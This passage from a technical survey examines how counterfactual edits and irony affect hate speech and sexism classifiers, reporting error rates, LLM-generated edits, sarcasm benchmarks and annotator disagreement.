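Simply adding these edits to a training set would make it larger and increase its share of harmless messages. Either change could affect a classifier, so Samory and colleagues removed one harmless original for each edit they added. A set of 1,000 messages would be made up as follows.

| Training set | Sexist originals | Harmless originals | Harmless edits |
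|---|---|---|---|
| Without edits | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| With edits | 500 | 250 | 250 |

The researchers kept half of the messages that were harmless to begin with, so that a model couldn't learn to recognize harmless messages by the editors' style. They also made two versions of each test, one with ordinary harmless messages and one that replaced all of these with edited sexist messages.

For comparison, they wrote a program that calls a message sexist if it contains any word from a list of gendered words, such as "mother" or "waitress". It reached a macro F1 of 73% on the older tweets. A model can therefore do fairly well on this data just by detecting mentions of men or women.

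A word-based model scored about 90% F1 on the ordinary version of the older tweets but below 70% on the version with edits. Training on edits made the models more accurate on edited messages and made BERT better at telling sexist insults from other rude messages. After training on all the sources with edits, BERT scored 63% F1 on the questionnaire statements, while the best model trained on those statements alone scored 72%.

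*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later used the same edits with a large RoBERTa model. When trained only on original messages, the model classified 49% of edited messages correctly. Adding human edits to the training data raised this to 92% and lowered accuracy on original messages by only one point, to 92%. The paper lists nearly equal numbers of sexist and harmless texts in the edited test, but all its published percentages are consistent with averages over three runs on 130 texts, which matches the number of harmless texts. If the test contained only those, the model trained on originals alone wrongly flagged about half of them, and adding edits reduced this to 8%.

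Messages from other sources are a better test, because a model can't score well on them by learning an editor's habits. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained models on the sexism edits and on hate speech edits from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, keeping the size of the training data fixed. The table gives macro F1 in percent on unedited texts.

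| Task and model | Same source, no edits | Same source, edits | New source, no edits | New source, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 84 | 81 | 56 | 66 |
| Sexism, word-based | 79 | 72 | 50 | 55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 98 | 93 | 63 | 66 |
| Hate speech, word-based | 92 | 72 | 49 | 57 |

Every model got worse on data from its own source and better on data from the new one. This is the expected result if the edits make models rely less on peculiarities of the training data, such as the link between football and sexism in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. BERT's gain of ten points on sexism is substantial, but with a macro F1 of 66% it still makes many mistakes.

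### How an edit can strengthen a shortcut

Sen and colleagues used word lists to categorize the differences between each edited sentence and its original. The categories were right for 89 of the 100 pairs they checked by hand. The table shows the percentage of edits that added or removed each kind of word. An edit can count in more than one row.

| Kind of word | Sexism edits | Hate speech edits |
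|---|---|---|
| Gendered words | 79 | 21 |
| Other group names and slurs | 15 | 23 |
| Words expressing emotion or judgement | 18 | 55 |
| Negation | 10 | 16 |
| Hedges | 1 | 13 |

Most edits to sexist sentences change who the sentence is about. One edit turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport". This teaches a model that the rest of the sentence isn't enough to make it sexist, but it also gives the model another harmless example without a gendered word.

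For example, a training set might have 100 sexist messages, all containing "women", and 100 harmless ones, 40 of which contain the word. Replacing half of the harmless messages with 50 edits, as in the experiments, would remove 20 of the 40 with "women".

| Edits used | Harmless messages with "women" | Share of messages with "women" that are sexist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 71% |
| All replace "women" with "people" | 20 | 83% |
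| All keep "women" and change something else | 70 | 59% |
| Half of each | 45 | 69% |

Harmless edits of sexist sentences make a word a stronger sign of sexism if they remove it, and a weaker sign if they keep it, for example by only adding or deleting "not".

The word-based models in the 2021 experiment show the first effect. A positive weight below is evidence of sexism, and a negative weight is evidence against it.

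| Word | Weight without edits | Weight with edits |
|---|---|---|
| women | 3.67 | 6.08 |
| woman | 2.39 | 4.31 |
| girl | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| football | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| people | −1.97 | −3.37 |

Weights aren't strictly comparable between two models, but their proportions within each model are informative. In the model trained without edits, "women" counted about 1.2 times as much as "football", compared with almost five times as much in the model trained with edits. "Person", "adults" and "grownups" also became strong signs that a message was harmless, presumably because editors had used them to replace gendered words. "Not" was among the 20 strongest signs of sexism only in the model trained with edits, possibly because some edits delete it.

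Sen and colleagues regard gendered words as core features of sexism, unlike words such as "football", whose association with it is accidental. Some reliance on gendered words is reasonable because sexism involves gender. But a woman describing her job and someone objecting to a sexist remark also use these words, and the more a model relies on them, the more likely it is to flag both statements as sexist.

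This also makes the results on edited messages harder to interpret. Since most editors removed a gendered word, a model could improve on that test by relying more on such words. A high score wouldn't show that the model could recognize a harmless sentence that still mentioned women.

### Fewer missed posts, more false alarms

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested models on such sentences. They took posts from new sources, keeping only those with gendered words to test the sexism models and those with group names and slurs to test the hate speech models. They also used HateCheck, limited to sentences about women for the sexism models. Each cell gives the error rate in percent, first for models trained without the edits and then for models trained with them.

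| Task and model | Test | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | New posts | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 |
| Sexism, word-based | New posts | 19 → 29 | 71 → 56 |
| Hate speech, BERT | New posts | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 |
| Hate speech, word-based | New posts | 12 → 31 | 93 → 53 |
| Sexism, BERT | HateCheck | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 |
| Sexism, word-based | HateCheck | 32 → 60 | 65 → 32 |
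| Hate speech, BERT | HateCheck | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 |
| Hate speech, word-based | HateCheck | 45 → 50 | 47 → 28 |

Training on edits lowered the false negative rate in every row but raised the false positive rate in all but one. For the BERT sexism model on new posts, the average of the two error rates fell from 40% to 35%, so the model improved, but most of the change looks like the effect of lowering the threshold for calling a post sexist. On HateCheck's sentences about women, the average stayed at about 45% because the false positive rate rose about as much as the false negative rate fell.

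Macro F1 doesn't show this trade-off. It rose from 57% to 65% for the BERT sexism model on new posts, but about half of those posts were sexist. If only 50 of every 1,000 posts with gendered words were sexist, the model trained on edits would catch about 16 more of them and flag about 200 more harmless posts. A platform would probably reject that trade-off, especially if the flagged posts included women's own accounts of harassment.

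The exception is the hate speech BERT model, whose false positive rate on HateCheck fell from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues found that the sentences only this version got right included friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore [IDENTITY]". They suggest that the model learned to recognize these from the many hate speech edits that replaced a hostile word with a kind one and kept the group's name. This fits the invented example, where such edits weaken the link between the group and the label.

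The choice of test probably helped too, because the hate speech edits come from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, whose themes closely resemble HateCheck's. Both versions of the model trained on texts from that dataset, so the resemblance can't explain the whole difference between them, but the edits supplied more of the denials and friendly statements that HateCheck contains. On new posts, the same model's false positive rate rose from 36% to 43%, which better indicates how it would behave on a real site.

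Editors turned hateful texts into harmless ones and harmless texts into hateful ones, but they edited sexist messages only to make them harmless. The sexism training data therefore cont
ains no examples of a small edit that makes a harmless sentence about women sexist. No comparison has isolated this difference, so its effect is unclear.

### Mixing the kinds of edit

If edits to gendered words strengthen the shortcut, other edits should cause fewer false alarms. Sen and colleagues tested this by training models on data that was 20% edits, either all of one kind or an equal mixture. The table shows their results, in percent, for posts that contain gendered words and come from the same source as the training data.

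| Edits in the training data | BERT, false positives | BERT, false negatives | Word-based, false positives | Word-based, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| Gendered words | 29 | 14 | 35 | 28 |
| Other edits | 27 | 13 | 23 | 28 |
| Equal mixture | 25 | 16 | 25 | 27 |

The word-based model behaved roughly as expected. Training on edits to gendered words raised its false positive rate by 11 points, while the other edits and the mixture left it almost unchanged. The pattern is weaker for BERT. The three BERT models trained with edits have false positive rates within four points of each other, or about 15 of the 385 harmless posts, and all three rates are higher than that of the model trained without edits.

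On HateCheck, training on edits to gendered words or group names also led to the highest false positive rates for both BERT models. For hate speech, training on a mixture of edits reduced false positives without lowering macro F1, so Sen and colleagues recommend a diverse set of edits.

These results provide little evidence about inserting "not" specifically, because the "other edits" include everything except changes to the group, and only a tenth of the sexism edits involve negation. A direct test would compare edits that add or delete "not" with an equal number that replace "women", and measure false positives on denials.

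The amount of edited data may also matter. In the main experiment, when randomly chosen edits made up 25% of the sexism data, the BERT model's false positive rate on posts from the same source was 41%, 12 points higher than when edits to gendered words alone made up 20%. A developer could start with a few edits and check false positives on posts that mention women before adding more.

### Edits by language models

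Editing by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with those of three language models: ChatGPT, the open model Flan-T5, and Polyjuice, which is built for altering sentences. They treated every edit as having reversed the label, as a fully automatic system would. The table gives the average number of words or word fragments changed.

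| Editor | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Flan-T5 and Polyjuice often changed too little. Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits from each model for each task. ChatGPT had failed to reverse the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. Calculated from the published totals, the combined failure rates for Flan-T5 and Polyjuice were about 79% for sexism and 84% for hate speech.

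ChatGPT had the opposite problem and often rewrote the whole sentence. "I do not like female engineering teachers" became "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." This is harmless, but so much has changed that a model can learn the label from the formal style. Among the edits that made sentences hateful, the five that a classifier found easiest to learn all came from ChatGPT and contained the word "filthy", so a classifier trained on many such edits could simply learn that word.

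ChatGPT's refusals created a worse kind of training example than its other failures. When asked to write some hateful sentences, it refused and explained that hate speech was harmful. The researchers filtered out refusals containing the words "As a language model", but others entered the training data with the label "hateful". A classifier trained on these examples learns that condemning hate is hateful, the same mistake classifiers make with counter-speech. For one such refusal, the published score implies that the trained model gave the label "hateful" a probability of only about 2%. Searching for labels to which a model gives such a low probability could help developers find these errors.

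Despite the bad labels, models trained on ChatGPT's edits did better on new sources than models trained on originals alone. Human edits worked even better for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. Sen and colleagues compared the models by macro F1, which doesn't show whether machine edits cause more false alarms than human ones.

Newer language models make better edits. Bae and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to change only a few important words in each sexist message. Their RoBERTa model scored 88% on the human-edited test when trained with these edits, close to the 92% it reached when trained with human edits. On statements about women at work from another source, the two versions scored 83.4% and 83.1%, compared with 81.0% for the model trained without edits.

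The training method may account for part of this result. For each original message, Bae and colleagues made an edit with the opposite label and a masked copy with the same label, in which a marker replaced an unimportant word. They then trained the model to represent the original as closer to the masked copy than to the edit. If *d* is the distance between two representations, the added loss is:

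max(0, *d*(original, masked copy) − *d*(original, edit) + margin)

For example, if the masked copy is 0.2 from the original, the edit is 0.5 from it, and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.7. The loss reaches zero only when the edit is at least 1 further from the original than the masked copy is. For sexism, Bae and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini's edits without this extra training, so we don't know how much the edits alone contribute.

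The method may also handle negation badly. To decide which words were unimportant, Bae and colleagues deleted one part of speech at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. In the sexism data, only verbs, nouns and adjectives counted as important. Grammar tools usually classify "not" as an adverb, so the method could mask it and train the model to treat "women are not as smart as men" the same as the sentence without "not". The paper does not test negation, so it is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter.

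*iFlip* (2026) tries to make edits more reliable by having a language model revise each one repeatedly in response to feedback. Compared with a single attempt, this roughly doubled how often edits changed a classifier's decision, but it took much longer. The tests used texts such as film reviews and news, where a changed label is easier to verify than in disguised or implied abuse. *Labels or Input?* (2025) applied editing to hateful memes and reports that training on the machine-made harmless versions improved F1, although a small subset of the new memes had quality problems.

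Automating the edits may save less money than it seems to. In Samory and colleagues' project, writing an edit cost 20 cents, and five labels at 6 cents each cost another 30 cents. If a language model wrote the edits for almost nothing but people still checked them to the same standard, the total cost would fall by only about 40%.

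## Ironic abuse and the problem of labelling it

When a sentence is edited, a classifier can learn from the changed words, but an ironic sentence can match a sincere one word for word. "I love how [IDENTITY] run this town" may be a compliment or a complaint, and readers need to know the speaker or the situation to tell which. Linguists disagree about whether sarcasm is a kind of irony, but readers of either have to work out a meaning that the words don't state.

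### Friendly words, hostile meaning, and the reverse

Irony can make abuse look friendly, and it can make a joke about abusers look abusive. Here is an invented example of each:

- "[IDENTITY] are so generous. They leave all the work to the rest of us."
- "Disgusting. [IDENTITY] held the door for my grandmother again."

The first sentence calls a group lazy. The second makes fun of people who are disgusted by the group whatever its members do.

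The invented word-count model from the first section had a bias of −2 and weights of +0.5 for the group term and +3 for "disgusting". Suppose "generous" has a weight of −1 because it mostly appears in friendly posts. The insult then scores −2.5, which gives a 0.08 probability of abuse, and the joke scores 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

Neither sentence contains a negation, so a rule for "not" can't correct either score, and Alexiou and Mertoguno's wrapper would find nothing to reverse. A program that detected irony and reversed the score of every ironic sentence would get these two right, but the intended meaning isn't always the opposite of the literal one. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) gives an example from a Turkish forum where somebody had asked whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world. One user answered, "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers rule the world."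 The answer ridicules the question and insults nobody. A classifier would probably give it a low score, and reversing that score would label a harmless joke as abuse.

### The argument for including irony

In 2019, a group of researchers that included three of HateCheck's creators argued that ironic abuse is still abuse, for three reasons. First, people use humour to hide and spread real hostility and to make it seem acceptable. Second, readers online often know nothing about the writer, so they may not realize that a post is a joke. Third, an ironic insult usually works only if the audience recognizes the prejudice behind it.

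The last two reasons also apply to jokes against abusers. The sentence about the grandmother makes no sense to someone who has never encountered the prejudice, and a reader who misses the joke sees only an insult. On their own, these reasons would justify removing satire of racism as well as racism itself.

The same researchers listed irony among five features of language that make abuse hard to detect. They proposed that dataset builders deliberately collect difficult examples instead of just searching for more abuse. In 2020, Vidgen and Derczynski argued more generally that effective detection depends on the right training data. The adversarial dataset that Vidgen and colleagues began collecting that year had a theme for hate expressed in positive words, but none for mock abuse.

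### How much irony ISHate contains

*An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023) presents ISHate, a dataset that records irony. It combines 29,116 messages from seven earlier datasets, and 11,247 of these messages are hateful. Annotators labelled a hateful message explicit if its words were hateful in their dictionary sense, and implicit if readers had to go beyond the literal meaning to recognise the hate. In one implicit example, a member of a white supremacist forum claims to be unable to tell North Florida from Nigeria.

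A separate label marks "subtle" messages, which convey their meaning literally but in a roundabout way. A message can therefore be both explicit and subtle, for example when a slur follows a long, polite opening.

Only 1,238 of the hateful messages (11%) are implicit. A linguist then marked which of 18 properties each implicit message had, and a message can have several. The table shows six of the properties.

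| Property | Messages | Share of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 729 | 59% |
| Exaggeration | 359 | 29% |
| Irony | 275 | 22% |
| Black humour | 144 | 12% |
| Rhetorical question | 134 | 11% |
| Sarcasm | 85 | 7% |

In ISHate, between 22% and 29% of the implicit hate is ironic or sarcastic, depending on how many messages have both labels. That is about 2% to 3% of all the hate in the dataset. These shares don't show how common irony is on real sites, because some of the dataset's sources consist of messages written on request or generated by a language model.

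In ISHate, the linguist labelled properties such as irony only in hateful messages, so a joke that ridicules racists has the same label as any other harmless message. A developer can't use the dataset to check whether a classifier flags such jokes.

DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, had the best F1 for explicit hate, at 0.85, but scored only 0.44 on implicit hate. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, reached 0.53 on implicit hate after the researchers added about 24,000 altered or generated implicit messages to its training data. Some of HateBERT's errors would not matter to a moderator, because it had labelled implicit hate as explicit hate. When the comparison included only implicit hate and harmless messages, its F1 was 0.67.

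The main results don't give a separate score for irony. Irony also wasn't among the five most common properties of the implicit messages that HateBERT misclassified, which were inference, missing context, sentiment, exaggeration and a need for outside knowledge. The least common of these appeared in 24% of the errors, so irony appeared in at most about 24%, compared with 22% of all implicit hate. Ironic messages therefore don't seem much harder for HateBERT to classify than other implicit ones, although this comparison rests on only about 80 errors.

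### Retraining on generated messages

Later in 2023, Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata, in *Playing the Part of the Sharp Bully*, used a version of GPT-3 to produce more implicit hate by imitating real messages from ISHate. A search procedure favoured wordings that HateBERT was unlikely to recognize as implicit hate.

They gave each message a difficulty score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that HateBERT assigned to the label "implicit hate". They then sorted the messages into easy, medium and hard, apparently by dividing the range of scores into three equal parts. A message with *p* = 0.2 would score 0.8 and count as hard.

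Annotators judged 70% of 140 generated messages to be implicit hate. Of these, 8% were easy, 2% medium and 90% hard. When GPT-3 generated messages without the search procedure, 78% were hard, so the procedure accounts for only a small part of the difficulty.

HateBERT assigned each message one of three labels, and a message also got a high difficulty score if the model gave a high probability to the explicit hate label. A "hard" message therefore wouldn't necessarily escape moderation.

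The paper's introduction describes retraining on all three groups, but the experiment used only hard messages, so it didn't test whether easy or medium ones would have worked as well. In each of three rounds, Ocampo and colleagues retrained HateBERT on 870 new, human-checked hard messages, together with equal numbers of harmless and explicit messages from ISHate. The table gives the results on ISHate's test set in percent.

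| Model | Precision, implicit hate | Recall, implicit hate | F1, implicit hate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50 | 56 | 53 | 10 |
| After round 1 | 43 | 82 | 56 | 15 |
| After round 2 | 45 | 82 | 58 | 15 |
| After round 3 | 36 | 82 | 50 | 18 |

The first round reduced the share of hateful messages that the model classified as harmless from about 15% to 10% (calculated from the published precision and recall), and later rounds did not reduce it further. The first round also raised the false positive rate by half, and the third raised it again without detecting any more implicit hate. One false positive was a remark about the fastest land animal on a continent, probably because "animal" is a common insult in the training data.

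Dinan and colleagues' models had developed the same bias after training on adversarial messages that were all offensive. Their crowdworkers also used sarcasm in 6% of the messages they wrote to fool the model. The researchers did not report results for ironic messages alone in either experiment, and the generated messages have no irony labels. The rise in recall from 56% to 82% could therefore include a large improvement on ironic messages or none.

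### Teaching a classifier about sarcasm

A more direct approach is to train one model to recognize both hate and sarcasm. The model has shared layers and a separate output for each task, and training on either task changes the shared layers. In *When Sarcasm Hurts*, Frenda, Patti and Rosso (2023) found that knowledge of sarcasm improved hate speech detection in Italian tweets about immigrants and other minorities. Frenda, in *Sarcasm and Implicitness in Abusive Language Detection*, reports a statistically significant gain of 33% from joint training, but doesn't state the baseline. In a student thesis, Renting (2023) trained a BERT model to detect sarcasm and irony along with sentiment and emotion, and found that the extra tasks can help with both explicit and implicit hate. Combining four tasks makes it hard to tell how much irony contributed.

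In *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) trained a model on sarcasm and then on hate speech. The sarcasm data came from a collection of 104,161 Reddit comments. On ETHOS, a set of 998 comments labelled for hate, the sarcasm training raised recall by 9.7% and F1 by 6%.

The cause of that gain is uncertain. The researchers kept BERT fixed and trained only the layers on top of it, using 40% of ETHOS, or about 400 comments. With so little training data, those layers might have benefited from almost any related task with thousands of examples. To separate the effect of sarcasm from the effect of extra data, the researchers would have needed to train another model first on an equally large task without sarcasm.

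Their results on implicit hate alone are less encouraging. Precision rose by 8.8%, but recall fell by 7.4%, so the model missed more of the hate that the sarcasm training was meant to help it find. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the model had become less likely to label anything hateful.

Sarcasm labels may also teach a model less about harmless jokes than hoped. In *The unbearable hurtfulness of sarcasm*, Frenda, Cignarella and colleagues found hurtful language throughout a collection of Italian sarcasm, and their error analysis showed that hostility leads to text being read as ironic or sarcastic. If a detector treats hostility as a sign of sarcasm, its output does little to show whether a sarcastic post is hateful.

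### Turkish sarcasm and language models

*SarcasTraps* tests both hateful and harmless sarcasm. Its 479 posts come from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site where users write entries under a shared title. Metin and Keküllüoğlu looked for discussions of Greeks, Jews or Israel, and immigrants in which hostility was likely. The set has 154 literal hateful posts, 94 sarcastic hateful ones, 124 literal harmless ones and 107 sarcastic harmless ones. In one sarcastic hateful post, the writer pretends to sympathize with Syrians at a beach, saying they must be tired from the war and deserve some fun.

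They fine-tuned two transformers, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, each on two Turkish hate speech datasets, called SU-HS and Mayda here, and then tested them. They also gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B a definition of hate speech in a Turkish prompt, without examples. The table gives the percentage of posts that each model labelled hateful. The figures for harmless posts are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

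| Model | Hateful, literal | Hateful, sarcastic | Harmless, literal | Harmless, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk (SU-HS) | 79 | 37 | 15 | 14 |
| BERTurk (Mayda) | 82 | 40 | 20 | 23 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (SU-HS) | 68 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (Mayda) | 66 | 32 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 82 | 26 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 76 | 42 | 60 |

Every fine-tuned model detected sarcastic hate at less than half the rate it detected literal hate. The researchers trained each of the four versions five times, and all 20 models missed the same 23 sarcastic posts, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the gap.

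GPT-4.1 caught 82% of the sarcastic hate, but it also flagged 55% of the harmless sarcasm. Many of these false positives were sarcastic political comments and criticism. GPT-4.1 flagged only 26% of the harmless literal posts, which came from the same kinds of discussion, so hostile discussion titles can't be the only reason it flagged so much harmless sarcasm.

GPT-4.1 catches much more of the hate than the fine-tuned models do, but averaging accuracy on hateful and harmless posts removes most of that lead. On sarcastic posts, this average is 63% for GPT-4.1, 61% for the best fine-tuned model and 58% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. On literal posts, the six models average between 76% and 86%. The language models seem mainly to have a lower threshold for calling sarcasm hateful, and to be only slightly better at telling hateful sarcasm from harmless sarcasm.

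Results in English are similar. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared language models with more and less safety training, prompting them to adopt political personas. The models with more safety training were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%), but all the models had serious trouble with irony. They were also overconfident, so a platform couldn't safely use their stated certainty to decide which jokes to send to human moderators.

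GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which may handle sarcasm better. Their HateCheck scores of more than 97 don't show whether they do, because HateCheck doesn't test humour.

### One label or several

Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their test suite because their interviewees disagreed about when it is hateful, as did earlier researchers. One interviewee called it "a value judgment thing". Annotators who labelled the sentences written for the suite had an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

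Annotators agree less about irony. Three native speakers independently labelled *SarcasTraps*, and their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm. Alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). These scores and the mix of labels imply that the annotators disagreed about hate in roughly 90 posts and about sarcasm in roughly 120.

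ISHate reports an agreement score of 0.793 for telling explicit hate from implicit hate, but none for irony, because only one person assigned those labels. Even the distinction between explicit and implicit hate is less stable than that score suggests, since ISHate took 617 messages that an earlier collection had labelled implicit and relabelled 317 of them explicit.

One response is to have annotators follow a written rule. Metin and Keküllüoğlu told annotators to work out what a sarcastic writer meant and then judge that meaning as if the writer had stated it directly. Under this rule, mock praise is treated as an insult and counts as hate. The answer about taxi drivers doesn't count as hate because it contains no hostility toward a group. After discussion, the annotators agreed on all but five posts, which they settled by majority vote.

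A rule like this gives a classifier a consistent target and handles both directions of irony, but annotators have to guess strangers' intentions. Two of the three annotators wrote the paper and the third was a student in their laboratory, so their consensus doesn't show that other readers would draw the same conclusions. Careful labelling is also slow. The ISHate annotators needed about 30 seconds for an explicit message and more than twice as long for an implicit or subtle one.

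The alternative is to keep the disagreement in the data. If three of five annotators call a joke hateful, a majority vote produces the label 1, and training pushes the model's probability *p* toward 1. If the dataset keeps the individual votes, the target can be 0.6 instead. The loss is then −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.6.

Another approach is to train separate models for different groups of annotators. In *Does anyone see the irony here?*, Frenda, Lo and colleagues (2023) compared 11 irony models trained on labels from people of different genders, ages and nationalities. For hate speech, the most important difference may be between the people a joke targets and everyone else. In *When Can Compliments and Humour Be Considered Hate Speech?*, Silva and Carvalho (2023) studied the question from the perspective of target groups in Portugal. If only one annotator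 in five belongs to the target group and only that person recognizes an insult, a majority vote discards the only informed label.

A platform that keeps the annotators' votes still has to decide which jokes to remove. A joke with a score of 0.6 stays up if the threshold is 0.7 and comes down if it is 0.5, so the value judgement passes from the annotators to whoever sets the threshold. Some disagreement is also error. The *SarcasTraps* annotators resolved nearly all of their disagreements through discussion, which suggests that many of the first labels reflected a missed joke or an unclear rule more than a lasting difference in values.

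A dataset could provide both the annotators' original votes and the label they agreed on after discussion, so users could choose between them. *SarcasTraps* includes only the final labels, so other researchers can't tell which posts the annotators first disagreed about.
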